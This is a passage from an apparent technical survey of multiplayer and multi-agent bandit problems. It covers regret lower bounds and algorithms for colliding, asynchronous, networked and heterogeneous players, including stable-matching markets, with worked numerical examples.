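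*Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, October 2026) gives the most recent overview. It describes the known guarantees for stochastic rewards as logarithmic or of order √T, under assumptions on the means. Besides *Meet Me at the Arm*, it cites one other 2026 paper on the problem, in which Izumi and Nakamura present a communication algorithm that uses several channels.

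A wide gap therefore remains, since the best lower bound is still the centralised one, while the best algorithms add terms of order log T for coordination. These terms arise because the algorithms require messages to fail with probability at most about 1/T. Players might be able to use shorter messages early on and repair mistakes later, but no one has proved whether this could lower the constant to the centralised value.

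### Rewards chosen by an adversary

Gan's own theorem concerns a harder problem, in which an adversary fixes the rewards of all arms for all rounds in advance. The players' regret is measured against the best fixed set of M arms. The adversary can block any message by setting rewards to zero for any number of rounds. Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke, in *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), achieved regret of order T^(3/4) for two players, up to logarithmic factors, and conjectured that without sensing or shared randomness no strategy could achieve regret of lower order than T^(2/3).

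Gan refuted the conjecture with a strategy whose regret is of order

M^(3/2) √(KT) (log(KMT))².

An adversary who blocks communication by setting rewards to zero also removes the reward that the players could have earned. Huang and colleagues use the same cancellation for an arm with a low mean, and here it is extended to rewards that change arbitrarily. The regret from sending a message therefore depends on how much reward was available while the players were sending it, not on how long it took.

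In Gan's protocol, the sender joins the receiver's arm or stays away according to the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the message's bits. The receiver learns nothing from a zero reward, but a positive reward proves that the sender stayed away, which gives the receiver one equation about the message. The receiver can decode the message once it has enough equations.

The conjecture was plausible because a single learner who is penalised for every change of arm has minimax regret of order T^(2/3), and here the players must communicate every change of assignment. Gan avoids most of these changes by having one coordinator explore in every round, while the other players change arms only about √(MT/K) times. Gan also formalised the mathematical results, except the claims about computing time, in the proof checker Lean.

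This is a minimax result, not a log T one, so it does not settle how close players can come to the centralised bound on a fixed stochastic instance. The guarantee is also loose at moderate horizons. For two players, five arms and a million rounds, the formula gives a regret bound of about 1.6 million even with a constant factor of 1, when no strategy can have regret above two million.

### Players who cannot communicate at all

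All the methods with a gap dependence close to the controller's rely on messages. To study what players can do without messages, researchers assume that a player who collides earns nothing but still observes a draw from the arm, as if it had been alone, so players cannot signal through collisions. The players may agree on a strategy beforehand and share a source of random numbers.

*Coordination without communication* (Bubeck and Budzinski, 2020) gives a strategy for two players and three arms with regret of order √(T log T) and, with very high probability, no collisions. Each player chooses an arm using its own estimates of the means. These estimates differ slightly between players, so the strategy has to prevent collisions whenever the two sets of estimates are close.

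This is hard to do, as an example with three arms shows. Suppose player A uses arm 1 and player B uses arm 2 when those two arms look best. If arm 3 overtakes arm 1, A should move to arm 3 while B stays on arm 2. If A moved to arm 2 and B to arm 3 instead, they would collide whenever A noticed the change first. If arm 1 next overtakes arm 2, B moves to arm 1, and if arm 2 then overtakes arm 3, A moves to arm 2. Arms 1 and 2 are the best pair again, but the players have swapped places, so somewhere among the possible estimates there must be a boundary where they either risk a collision or use a worse arm.

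The strategy accepts the worse arm in a narrow strip along the boundary, where one player pulls the third arm while the other switches arms, so that only one of them moves at a time. The strip becomes thinner as the estimates improve, and the common random numbers determine its position, so any given instance is unlikely to lie inside it. *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) extends the method to any number of players and arms, with a regret bound of order M K^(11/2) √(T log T) and a probability of at most 1/T that any collision occurs.

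A regret of √T on every instance is far from logarithmic. In *The Pareto Frontier of Instance-Dependent Guarantees in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, Liu and Sellke (2022) proved that players without communication can achieve regret of order 1/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, as communicating players can, for any one gap chosen in advance, but not for two widely separated gaps at once. If a strategy achieves regret of order 1/Δ₁ at a gap Δ₁, its regret at a much smaller gap Δ₂ must be at least about 1/(Δ₁Δ₂).

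For example, if we ignore constants and logarithms, a regret of 10 at a gap of 0.1 means a regret of at least 1,000 at a gap of 0.01, where players who communicate could have 100. A strategy can instead aim for a regret of 1/Δ² at every gap, or of √T at every gap. Liu and Sellke show that neither can be substantially improved everywhere. They conclude that players should not tune a strategy to large gaps unless they are very confident that the gap is large.

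The lower bound holds even if every player sees a draw from every arm in each round, so it comes from the swap described above, not from a lack of exploration. It is consistent with the factor-M constant for players who ignore their collisions, because that constant leaves out the bounded loss of order 1/Δ² from disagreements in Alternate Exploration. Liu and Sellke's result implies that a loss of about this size is unavoidable for any strategy that has to work at all gaps.

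### Players who come and go

Devices on a radio network rarely transmit in every round. Boursier and Perchet mention networks in which each device may transmit at most 1% of the time. *Constant or Logarithmic Regret in Asynchronous Multiplayer Bandits with Limited Communication* (Richard, Boursier and Perchet, 2024) studies a model in which each of M players is active with the same probability p in each round, independently of the others. There are at least as many players as arms, and the players choose their arms before they know who will be active.

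Several players can now usefully share an arm. If n players share an arm, it yields a reward only when exactly one of them is active, which happens with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). The benchmark is the best assignment of players to arms, which depends on M and p as well as on the means. With p = 0.1 and five players on the five-arm instance, the best assignment puts two players on the 0.9 arm, two on the 0.8 arm and one on the 0.7 arm. With fifteen players the numbers are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1, so every arm is in use.

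Regret can stay bounded when the best assignment uses every arm, because the players keep learning about all the arms while playing it. If the best assignment leaves some arms empty, the players have to visit those arms to check that they are not better than they seem, and regret again grows as log T.

Richard and colleagues handle both cases with an algorithm called Cautious Greedy. It follows the assignment that looks best so far, but does not abandon an arm until it is confident that the best assignment leaves one empty. The regret is of order

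1/r + Σ log T/Δ₍ⱼ₎,

where the sum runs over the arms that the best assignment leaves empty and Δ₍ⱼ₎ is the difference between such an arm's mean and that of the worst arm in use. The number r is the smallest change in the means that would alter the optimal assignments the algorithm considers. The omitted factors depend on K, M, p and the reliability of communication. Two lower bounds show that neither term can be removed in general. When all players are always active and there are no more of them than arms, the logarithmic term has the same form as the centralised bound. The players are not fully decentralised, however, since they exchange statistics through a central gateway about log T times.

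If players have different activation probabilities, the benchmark itself is hard to compute. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) proves that finding the best assignment is NP-hard, even when all the means and probabilities are known. A greedy method that places players one at a time, each where it adds the most reward, earns at least 1/e (about 37%) of the optimum. Placing the most active players first raises this guarantee to 1/√e (about 61%).

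These are worst cases. If every player is active with probability at most q, the greedy method achieves at least a fraction e^(−q) of the optimum, which is 99% for devices that are active at most 1% of the time. A 1% shortfall in every round is still linear regret, so a learner that relies on the greedy method can aim for logarithmic regret only against the greedy assignment, not the true optimum.

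The problem is easier when players are active on a regular schedule. Zhou and colleagues extended their work on SynCD to players who are active periodically and can sense collisions. They proved the first lower bound for this setting and gave a distributed algorithm with logarithmic regret.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, let players join and leave at arbitrary times without a common clock, though they can still sense collisions. The number of active players never exceeds half the number of arms. The regret of their algorithm, ACE, is of order

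√(T log T) + log T/Δ²,

where Δ is here the smallest gap between any two arms. The second term comes from collisions while players explore at random. The first is the price of noticing departures. When the player on the best arm leaves, the others gain by taking its place, but they can find out only by trying an arm that they believe to be occupied.

Suppose each player makes such a check with probability ε per round. The checks add about εT to the regret, and a departure goes unnoticed for about (log T)/ε rounds, which adds regret of the same order. The two terms are equal when ε is about √(log T/T), and each is then about √(T log T). The theorem is an upper bound for ACE, so it does not prove that every algorithm must incur this much regret when players can leave without warning.

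## What is the benchmark when agents share observations over a network?

In some networks, agents lose nothing when they choose the same arm. Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2024), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of networked computers that each choose a hardware configuration. The model has M agents and K arms, and each arm has the same mean reward for every agent. In every round, each agent pulls an arm and receives its own independent draw, even if others pull the same arm. It can then send messages to its neighbours in a connected graph, which can pass them on in later rounds.

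All the agents can use the best arm at once, so the most they can expect to earn per round is Mμ⋆, not the sum of the M highest means. An agent's individual regret is the amount by which its own expected reward falls short of Tμ⋆. Group regret is the sum of the individual regrets. If Nₐ(T) counts the pulls of arm a by all agents together, the group regret is

R(T) = M T μ⋆ − E[total reward] = Σₐ Δₐ E[Nₐ(T)],

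where Δₐ is again the gap to the best arm.

### The group bound

The single-player proof carries over if all the agents' pulls count as one body of evidence. Messages, like choices, follow the same rules on the true and the altered instance, so they add no evidence of their own. If only an inferior arm a is altered, the group's combined evidence is therefore E[Nₐ(T)] KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ), whichever agents made the pulls. A uniformly good algorithm again needs log T nats, so

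lim inf R(T) / log T ≥ Σₐ Δₐ / KL(νₐ, ν⋆).

The bound is the single-player constant for any number of agents. The proof includes every agent's observations, so it already covers any information that one agent passes to another.

On the five-arm instance, the lower bound on the group's total regret is 5.00 log T. Ten isolated agents, each running an asymptotically optimal algorithm, have a total regret of 50.0 log T. At a million rounds, the group bound is about 69 and the isolated agents' regret is about 691. *Asymptotic Optimality for Decentralised Bandits* (Newton, Ganesh and Reeve, 2021) obtains asymptotically the same bound by treating M agents over T rounds as one learner that makes MT pulls. For ten agents and a million rounds, this gives 5.00 log(10⁷) ≈ 81 instead of 69, but the ratio of log(MT) to log T tends to 1 as T grows for any fixed M.

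Their own algorithm attains the constant exactly for Bernoulli arms with a unique best arm, although agents share only the names of arms. Each agent has a permanent share of the arms to explore. At the end of each phase, it asks a random neighbour which arm that neighbour pulled most. In the next phase, it uses the KL-UCB index to choose among its own share, the recommended arm and the arm it pulled most itself. Once the best arm's name has spread, each agent compares only its own share with the best arm.

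With five agents and one arm each, the individual constants are 0, 2.25, 1.30, 0.78 and 0.67, which add up to 5.00. DPE2, the network algorithm of Wang and colleagues, also attains the group constant, but it relies on a leader. Neither algorithm divides the regret equally among the agents, and the group bound does not require an equal division.

### Averaging by gossip

The DDUCB algorithm in *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits* (Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2018) lets agents pool their data without a leader or a prior division of the arms. It uses gossip, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. If the weights into and out of every agent add up to 1, the numbers normally converge to the network average. The remaining error is multiplied each round by |λ₂|, the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight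 matrix in absolute value. On a ring where each agent gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour, |λ₂| is 0.873 for ten agents and 0.9987 for 100.

For each arm, the agents average the sum of the rewards and, separately, the number of pulls in this way. The ratio of the two averages estimates the arm's mean, and M times the average number of pulls estimates the group's total pulls. But recent data have not yet spread, so an agent's latest rewards would count far too heavily in its own estimates.

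DDUCB therefore makes decisions from older data. It divides time into stages of C rounds, and each agent keeps three sets of records:

- fully mixed data, from which it computes an upper confidence bound for each arm at the start of the stage;
- data from the previous stage, which it mixes with its neighbours' during the current one;
- new rewards from the arm it is pulling, which it sets aside for the next stage.

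An accelerated form of gossip reduces the necessary stage length to

C = ⌈log(44M) / √(2 log(1/|λ₂|))⌉.

The data behind a decision are never more than 2C − 1 rounds out of date. For a UCB algorithm, a delay of d rounds adds at most d Σ Δₐ to the regret, because the learner keeps pulling an inferior arm only until the missing data arrive. Since M agents wait at the same time, the delay costs the group about M times as much. For rewards with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ², Martínez-Rubio and colleagues proved that the group regret is below

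34.9 σ² Σ log(MT)/Δₐ + (M(6C + 1) + 4) Σ Δₐ,

with the first sum over the inferior arms. Only the first term grows with T, and its coefficient does not depend on the graph. The second term is the price of slow communication.

For the five-arm instance (with σ² = 1/4) and a million rounds, the guarantee has these two parts:

| Ring | Stage length C | Logarithmic part | Graph part |
|---|---|---|---|
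| 10 agents | 12 | 2,740 | 881 |
| 100 agents | 164 | 3,130 | 118,000 |

The logarithmic part is about 170 log(MT), so its coefficient is 34 times the lower bound's. Most of this gap comes from the UCB method, since the guarantee for a single UCB1 learner has a coefficient of 156. For Gaussian arms with variance σ², the ratio of the two coefficients is about 17 on every instance, so DDUCB is order-optimal but not asymptotically optimal.

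The graph-dependent part of the DDUCB guarantee does not affect the limit, but it makes up most of the guarantee for 100 agents. By the asymptotic formula, a hundred isolated optimal learners would have a total regret of only about 6,900, and the DDUCB guarantee does not fall below their regret until about 10¹⁵⁶ rounds. The algorithm did much better than its guarantee in simulations by Martínez-Rubio and colleagues on rings and grids of 100 to 225 agents, where its regret was almost flat after a few stages.

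Some initial regret is unavoidable on any graph. In the first round, the M agents have no information, so if the arms are in random order, their expected combined regret is M Σ Δₐ / K. For ten agents on the five-arm instance, this is 2.4, far below the 881 in the guarantee.

### Lower bounds across graphs

Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Regret Lower Bounds in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, state a lower bound of order log T for complete, regular and other connected graphs, whether fixed or changing, and for random graphs. They start with the complete graph, where every agent receives all observations. Agents there can ignore some of their links and imitate any algorithm for a sparser graph, so removing links cannot lower the best achievable regret. The lower bound for the complete graph therefore applies to every graph, but because it is the same for all of them, it does not measure how much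 regret a sparse graph adds.

The theorem also gives no constant, and its regret is an average over the agents. The constant must shrink at least as fast as 1/M, because the algorithm of Newton and colleagues has an average regret of only (5.00/M) log T on the five-arm instance. Multiplying the bound by M therefore does not give a group bound that grows like M log T. The theorem is worded for any algorithm, but like the Lai–Robbins bound, it holds only for uniformly good ones.

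For adversarial rewards that differ between agents, Xu and Klabjan also claim a lower bound of order T^(2/3) on certain graphs with only T^(2/15) agents. In the instance they use, arm 1 is at least as good on average as arm 2 for every agent in every round. Always pulling arm 1 therefore has zero regret, and the proof fails. The claim also conflicts with a later result by Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*. They proved that the minimax regret per agent is of order

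√((ρ^(−1/2) + K/M) T),

up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the spectral gap, a measure of how fast gossip mixes. On any connected graph, suitable weights keep ρ at least of order 1/M². With T^(2/15) agents, the regret is then at most about T^0.57. The term in ρ is a proved cost of the graph, but it concerns the worst adversarial losses and not a fixed stochastic instance.

### Does slow spreading add a fixed cost?

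Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks*, study links that fail at random. Each link of a fixed base graph works with probability p in each round, independently of the others. The agents' rewards may differ, and regret depends on each arm's average mean over all agents. For Gaussian arms with variance 1, they prove the group lower bound Σ (2/Δₐ) log T, which contains neither p nor the graph. For a complete base graph, the upper bound for their algorithm is of order

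Σ log T/Δₐ + K M log T / p.

The graph term grows with log T, so it does not become negligible at long horizons. With ten agents, five arms and p = 1/2, the graph term is 100 log T, ignoring constant factors, while the first term is 19.5 log T for gaps like those in the five-arm instance.

To explain the gap between the two bounds, they argue that the slow spread of information unavoidably adds regret. On a ring, information from one agent takes about M/p rounds to reach everyone. Summing this delay over M agents gives added regret of order M²/p, independent of T. They present this as intuition and leave a formal proof to future work.

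The argument establishes a delay, but a delay causes regret only if agents pull inferior arms while they wait. When the means are the same for everyone, an agent can learn from its own pulls and from those of nearby agents. On a long ring where every link works, an agent has received about t² observations by round t. After 40 rounds it has about 1,600, regardless of how many agents are too far away for their observations to have reached it.

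Barnea and colleagues turned this advantage into a theorem. Their agents repeatedly sample all arms still in contention, share their rewards, and drop an arm when they or a neighbour can rule it out. Each agent's individual regret is at most of order

(1/M) Σ log T/Δₐ + K² + K√(log T),

which does not depend on the diameter of the graph, the largest distance between two agents. Multiplied by M, the extra terms grow only in proportion to M. With p = 1, an unavoidable group cost of order M² is therefore false for agents with identical arms.

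The intuition can be correct when the agents' rewards differ. Suppose there are two arms, and only the agents in one quarter of a ring receive rewards that depend on which arm they pull. Consider two instances, one where arm 1 is better and one where arm 2 is better, each with an average gap of Δ over the whole group. Agents in the opposite quarter cannot tell the instances apart until a message has crossed at least M/4 links, which takes about M/(4p) rounds. Until then, the per-round losses of each of these M/4 agents on the two instances add up to Δ. The group regret on one of the instances is therefore at least about M²Δ/(32p) if the horizon is long enough. This supports the order M²/p in the worst case, but not on every instance, and it does not explain the factor log T in the upper bound.

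### How often agents need to communicate

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2015), in *Regret vs. Communication*, found the exact asymptotic price of infrequent communication in a simpler model, where all agents exchange all their data at fixed rounds. Suppose the next exchange is due at round T and the previous one took place at round T^α. By round T, the group has pulled an inferior Bernoulli arm x log T / kl(μₐ, μ⋆) times. A fraction α of those pulls was already common knowledge at the last exchange. Each agent needs log T / kl(μₐ, μ⋆) pulls in its own records, counting the shared ones. Adding up the records of all M agents counts the shared pulls M times instead of once, so x + (M − 1)αx ≥ M, or

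x ≥ M / (1 + (M − 1)α).

They proved this bound for the worst horizons and gave an algorithm that attains it. If the agents exchange data at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, α tends to 1 and there is no asymptotic loss. This schedule requires only 20 exchanges in a million rounds. If the agents instead exchange data at rounds 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, each the square of the one before, α is 1/2. Ten agents on the five-arm instance then have a constant of 9.1, compared with 5.00 for full communication and 50.0 for none.

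If M agents know the horizon T, sharing their observations once, at round T^(1/M), is enough asymptotically. By then each agent has made about 1/M of the necessary pulls, so their pooled observations are sufficient until round T. With ten agents and a million rounds, however, they would share at round 4, before any agent has tried all five arms.

More communication can increase regret. In a simulation with two agents, arms with means 0.9 and 0.8, and 65,536 rounds, Liu, Chen and Zhang compared a single exchange at round 4,096 with an exchange in each of the first 4,096 rounds. The agents pulled the inferior arm about 500 times with the single exchange and about 700 times with the frequent exchanges. Agents that shared observations in every early round had explored less by round 4,096, and each then had to make the missing pulls alone.

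### Comparing like with like

Comparing individual regret with the group bound can badly distort an evaluation. The leading terms for ten agents on the five-arm instance are as follows.

| Method | Largest individual regret | Group regret |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated optimal learners | 5.00 log T | 50.0 log T |
| One leader explores for all | 5.00 log T | 5.00 log T |
| Equal shares of optimal exploration | 0.50 log T | 5.00 log T |

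Individual regret has to be compared with the group bound divided by M. If it is compared with the full group bound of 5.00 log T, isolated learners look optimal although they do not cooperate, and agents who share exploration equally seem to beat the bound by a factor of ten. Even after dividing by M, individual regret cannot distinguish the first two methods, whose group regrets differ tenfold.

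Group regret also doesn't count any loss from sending messages, whereas players who signal through collisions lose reward by doing so. On a ring of ten agents, each agent running DDUCB sends ten numbers to each neighbour in every round, for a total of 200 million numbers over a million rounds. By the asymptotic formulas, cooperation can save at most 622 units of reward compared with isolated optimal learners. Cooperation would therefore be a net loss if sending each number were equivalent to losing more than about three millionths of a unit.

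Sending fewer numbers per round makes DDUCB's stages longer. With one number per round instead of ten, C rises from 12 to 120, and the graph part of the guarantee rises from 881 to about 8,660, while the logarithmic part stays the same. The number of messages still grows in proportion to T, but the regret avoided by communicating grows only like log T. If each message is counted as any fixed positive amount of regret, isolated learners therefore do better once the horizon is long enough.

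Exchanges at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on need far fewer messages. If every agent sends its ten totals to the nine others each time, the group sends 18,000 numbers in a million rounds, and sharing is worthwhile if each number sent counts as less than about 0.035 units of regret. Both the number of messages and the reduction in regret then grow like log T. In DPE2, the expected number of transmitted bits stays finite even over an infinite horizon. Boursier and Perchet note that its messages are single bits, although its regret has a communication term that grows with the graph's diameter. On a fixed graph, the sum of regret and weighted communication is therefore lower for DPE2 than for isolated learners at long enough horizons, whatever weight each bit is given.

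## What is the benchmark when players value the arms differently?

The same radio channel can work well for one device and badly for another, because signals weaken with distance and fade unevenly. Arms are heterogeneous when their means differ between players. The total reward then depends on which player gets which arm, so finding the best M arms is not enough. A matching is an assignment that gives each player a different arm.

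Suppose two players have the following mean rewards on two arms.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Player 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both players would rather have arm 1. If player 2 gets it, the pair earns 1.6 per round, and if player 1 gets it, they earn 1.1. A planner who wants the largest total reward therefore gives arm 1 to player 2. On a job platform, however, the arms may be tasks whose owners have preferences too. If the owner of task 1 prefers player 1, the planner's assignment is unlikely to last, since that owner and player 1 would both gain by working together. Maximizing total reward and finding an assignment that lasts are separate goals, each with its own lower bound.

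### The largest total reward

When the goal is to maximize total reward, regret compares the players' total reward with that of the best matching, m⋆. The gap Δₘ of another matching m is the total reward of m⋆ minus that of m, and Δ is the smallest of these gaps.

In 1997, Graves and Lai extended the Lai–Robbins bound to a broad class of decision problems. Combes, Talebi and colleagues (2015), in *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited*, applied their result to problems in which each choice has several parts, such as a matching. Suppose that the rewards are independent Bernoulli draws and that only one matching is best. For every uniformly good controller, the limit inferior of R(T)/log T is then at least the value of this optimisation problem:

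minimise Σₘ xₘ Δₘ over all xₘ ≥ 0,

subject to Σₘ xₘ Dₘ(λ) ≥ 1 for every confusing instance λ.

xₘ log T is the number of rounds in which the controller plays the inferior matching m. Dₘ(λ) is the evidence against λ from one such round, which is the sum of the KL divergences for the M pairs in m. A confusing instance makes some other matching the best but leaves the mean of every pair in m⋆ unchanged. Only such instances matter, because the controller plays m⋆ in nearly every round and would detect any change in those means without adding regret. The problem is to find the lowest-regret exploration plan that collects log T nats of evidence against every confusing instance.

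The example has only one inferior matching to explore, which puts player 1 on arm 1 and player 2 on arm 2. A confusing instance must raise the sum of those two means from 1.1 to just above 1.6, with the increase split in any way between the players. The split that is hardest to detect puts the means at about 0.96 and 0.64. One round of exploration gives about 0.44 nats of evidence against it, so the constant is 0.5/0.44, or about 1.14. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 16.

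With a single player, the optimisation problem gives the Lai–Robbins constant, and with homogeneous arms it gives the centralised bound of Anantharam and colleagues. In general its value has no simple formula, because one round tests several pairs at once and a confusing instance can change several means at once. Combes and colleagues give a formula for a symmetric case with M players and M arms. Each player has mean a on an arm of its own and a lower mean b on all the others, and the constant is

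M(M − 1)(a − b) / (2 kl(b, a)).

Each of the M(M − 1) wrong pairs needs log T/(2 kl(b, a)) trials, half as many as a single learner would need to rule out an arm with mean b. Half is enough because any other matching moves at least two players, and evidence from both counts. For five players with a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the constant multiplying log T is 22.9, so the lower bound on regret is about 317 over a million rounds.

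In this family, Δ = 2(a − b), and the constant is close to M(M − 1)/(2Δ) when the means are near 1/2. Boursier and Perchet state the general order as KM/Δ on some instances. This is M times the order K/Δ for homogeneous arms, because the controller must learn MK means instead of K.

Graves and Lai's approach also yields an algorithm that attains the constant, but it solves the optimisation problem again in every round and, according to Combes and colleagues, performs rather poorly at finite horizons. Their own algorithm, ESCB, computes an upper confidence bound for each matching. Its regret is at most of order √M KM log T/Δ, and in simulations with five players it came close to the lower bound. The number of possible matchings grows from 120 with five players and five arms to 3.6 million with ten of each, so ESCB soon becomes impractical.

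### Game of Thrones

Players without a controller must do more than avoid collisions. If player 1 starts on arm 1 in the example, it will refuse to swap, and the pair will keep earning 1.1 instead of 1.6. To find the best matching, the players must take into account how much each of them values each arm, not only which arm each prefers.

In *On Regret-Optimal Learning in Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits*, Nayyar, Kalathil and Jain (2015) let the players bid for arms in an auction, with a fixed charge for each negotiation. The players alternate between exploration and exploitation phases. Each exploitation phase is twice as long as the previous one, so there are about log₂ T phases of each kind. If all exploration phases have the same length, the regret is of order log T, provided that length is sufficient for a gap the players do not know. Exploration phases that slowly lengthen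 are eventually long enough for any gap, but the regret rises to order (log T)^(1+δ) for a small δ > 0.

Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, achieved nearly the same growth rate without any negotiation or messages. Their players estimate their own means and then play a game with random moves. At any time a player is either content, in which case it nearly always repeats its last arm, or discontent, in which case it picks arms at random. After trying an arm, a player becomes content with a probability proportional to

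u ε^(u_max − u),

where u is its estimated mean for that arm (or zero after a collision), u_max is its highest estimate for any arm, and ε is a small number.

Roughly, the players settle on a matching only if each becomes content with it, so these probabilities multiply. The product contains ε raised to the sum of the players' shortfalls from their favourite arms. In the example, this sum is 0.1 for the best matching and 0.6 for the other. With ε = 0.001, the factor is about 32 times as large for the best matching, so the players spend most of the game in that matching. They then exploit the arms on which they were most often content.

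Game of Thrones is not order-optimal relative to the Graves–Lai bound, because the ratio of its regret to log T grows without limit. But with δ = 0.1, the extra factor (log T)^δ is only 1.3 at a million rounds and 1.4 at 10¹². The larger problem is the time the game takes to settle, which depends heavily on the instance. Good values for the algorithm's parameters also depend on Δ, which the players do not know.

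### BEACON

Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the extra power of log T with BEACON, an algorithm for players who can detect collisions. A leader collects everyone's statistics, adds a confidence bonus to each estimated mean and computes the matching with the largest total. The players then keep that matching for a batch of about as many rounds as they have already spent on its least explored player-arm pair.

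Players send their statistics through deliberate collisions, as in SIC-MMAB, but only when the number of trials of a player-arm pair has roughly doubled. They send the change in the estimated mean since the last message, leaving out the leading zeros. Since the estimate changes little once it is accurate, an average message takes a bounded number of rounds. Each of the MK pairs has about log₂ T updates, and each round of communication adds at most M to the regret, so communication adds regret of order M²K log T in total.

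Apart from factors logarithmic in K, BEACON's total regret is of order M²K log T/Δ. An earlier algorithm, METC, was guaranteed regret of order M³K log T/Δ, and only when a single matching was best. In simulations on 100 random instances with five players, five arms and a million rounds, BEACON's regret was on average about a sixth of METC's. On a separate test instance, BEACON's regret was comparable to that of a centralised algorithm, while the regret of the Game of Thrones algorithm was more than 100 times as large.

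Shi and colleagues conclude that BEACON closes the gap to the centralised lower bound, which they give as order M²K log T/Δ. This bound comes from *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2014) and applies when rewards may be correlated. In its proof, a learner chooses between separate paths of M links each. The links on a path succeed or fail together, so observing all M provides no more evidence than observing one. If the links were independent, the learner would get M times as much evidence and the bound would be lower by a factor of M.

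For independent rewards, BEACON's guarantee is therefore a factor of M above the order KM/Δ. The proof for correlated rewards does not apply directly to matchings, because different matchings can share pairs, whereas the paths in that proof share no links. In the symmetric example with five players, M²K/Δ is about 312, while the exact constant is 22.9. BEACON's guarantee has the right dependence on T and Δ, but unlike DPE's guarantee for homogeneous arms, it does not match the lower bound exactly.

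### Stable matchings

The other goal applies when the arms also have preferences. *Dominate or Delete* (Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman, 2020) gives the example of a platform where workers request tasks and each task goes to the highest-rated worker who requests it. The other applicants receive nothing in that round. When several players choose the same arm, one of them still gets its reward, unlike in the collision model.

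A matching is stable if no player and arm would both prefer each other to their current partners. If both arms in the opening example prefer player 1, the only stable matching gives arm 1 to player 1 and arm 2 to player 2. The stable regret of player i compares its reward with what it would earn in the stable matching, now written m⋆:

Rᵢ(T) = T μ(i, m⋆(i)) − E[reward of player i],

where μ(i, a) is player i's mean reward on arm a.

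Stable regret can be negative. If a platform gave arm 1 to player 2 in every round, player 1 would have a stable regret of 0.1 per round and player 2 would have −0.6. Their total regret would fall by 0.5 per round, even though the matching was never stable. A low total therefore does not show that an algorithm has found a stable matching.

Sankararaman and colleagues study markets known as serial dictatorships, in which all arms rank the players in the same order. The only stable matching gives player 1 its favourite arm, player 2 its favourite among the rest, and so on. The paper proves that lower-ranked players cannot avoid regret of order log T/Δ², where Δ is now a gap between one player's means for two arms. A higher-ranked player needs about log T/Δ² trials to rule out an arm that is worse by Δ. The player loses only Δ per trial, but it may displace a lower-ranked player, who loses much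 more.

*Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact constants multiplying log T in each player's regret for two players and two arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1. Player 1, who has priority, has means Δ and 0 on arms 1 and 2, and player 2 has means 0 and γ. Player 1 must try arm 2 at least (2/Δ²) log T times. Player 1 loses Δ and player 2 loses γ on each trial, so the constants are 2/Δ for player 1 and 2γ/Δ² for player 2. With Δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, player 1 loses 20 log T and player 2 loses 200 log T. The players can attain these constants if player 1 follows KL-UCB and player 2 takes the remaining arm.

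In this market, the stable matching also has the largest total reward. But the lower-bound constant for total reward, given by the Graves–Lai problem, is 4/(Δ + γ), or about 3.6, compared with 220 for stability. If player 1's mean on arm 2 were 0.11 instead of 0, the stable matching would be different, but switching to it would reduce the total reward by almost 1. A planner who wants stability must rule out this possibility, which a planner interested only in total reward can ignore.

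UCB-D3, the algorithm of Sankararaman and colleagues, attains regret of order log T/Δ² without a controller. In each phase, a player uses an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule on the arms that no higher-ranked player has claimed. Each player then uses collisions to announce the arm it obtained most often, and lower-ranked players avoid that arm in the next phase. The players rebuild the list of claimed arms each phase, so an early mistake does not exclude an arm permanently.

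### When the arms must learn too

*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (Basu, 2025) allows any preferences and assumes that neither side knows its own at the start. Several stable matchings may then exist, and a platform could alternate between unstable ones in a way that gives players negative regret. Basu therefore proves a lower bound for binary stable regret, the expected number of rounds in which the matching is not stable.

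The bound again has the Graves–Lai form, but each round with an unstable matching adds 1 to the regret. A confusing instance has the same mean as the true instance for every pair in the true instance's stable matchings, but the two instances have no stable matching in common. Suppose there are two players and three arms with Bernoulli rewards. Each player's stable partner has mean 0.9, and the third arm has mean 0.7 for both players. Each player must try the third arm about log T/kl(0.7, 0.9) ≈ 6.5 log T times. Only one player can use it at a time, so the matching must be unstable in at least about 13 log T rounds, which is about 180 rounds when T is one million.

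The bound can also be zero. Suppose player 1 prefers arm 1 and player 2 prefers arm 2, but arm 1 prefers player 2 and arm 2 prefers player 1. Both possible matchings are then stable, because in each one either both players or both arms have their first choice. Basu proves that some uniformly good policy has bounded regret on this instance.

For a central platform, Basu gives an algorithm that plays a matching as soon as it is stable under every ranking still compatible with the data. Its binary stable regret is at most of order K log T/Δ_A², where Δ_A is never smaller than the smallest gap in the market and can be far larger. The algorithm often does not need to learn which of two nearly equal arms is better, because a matching can be stable either way. It explores by a simple rotation, and Basu leaves a tight bound as an open problem. Binary stable regret does not measure how much reward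 each player loses in the unstable rounds.

### What a platform has to learn

Xu and colleagues answer that question for serial dictatorships with a central platform. The platform knows the players' priority order. In every round, it assigns each player an arm and sees all the rewards, which are Gaussian with variance 1. Only each player's mean reward from each arm is unknown.

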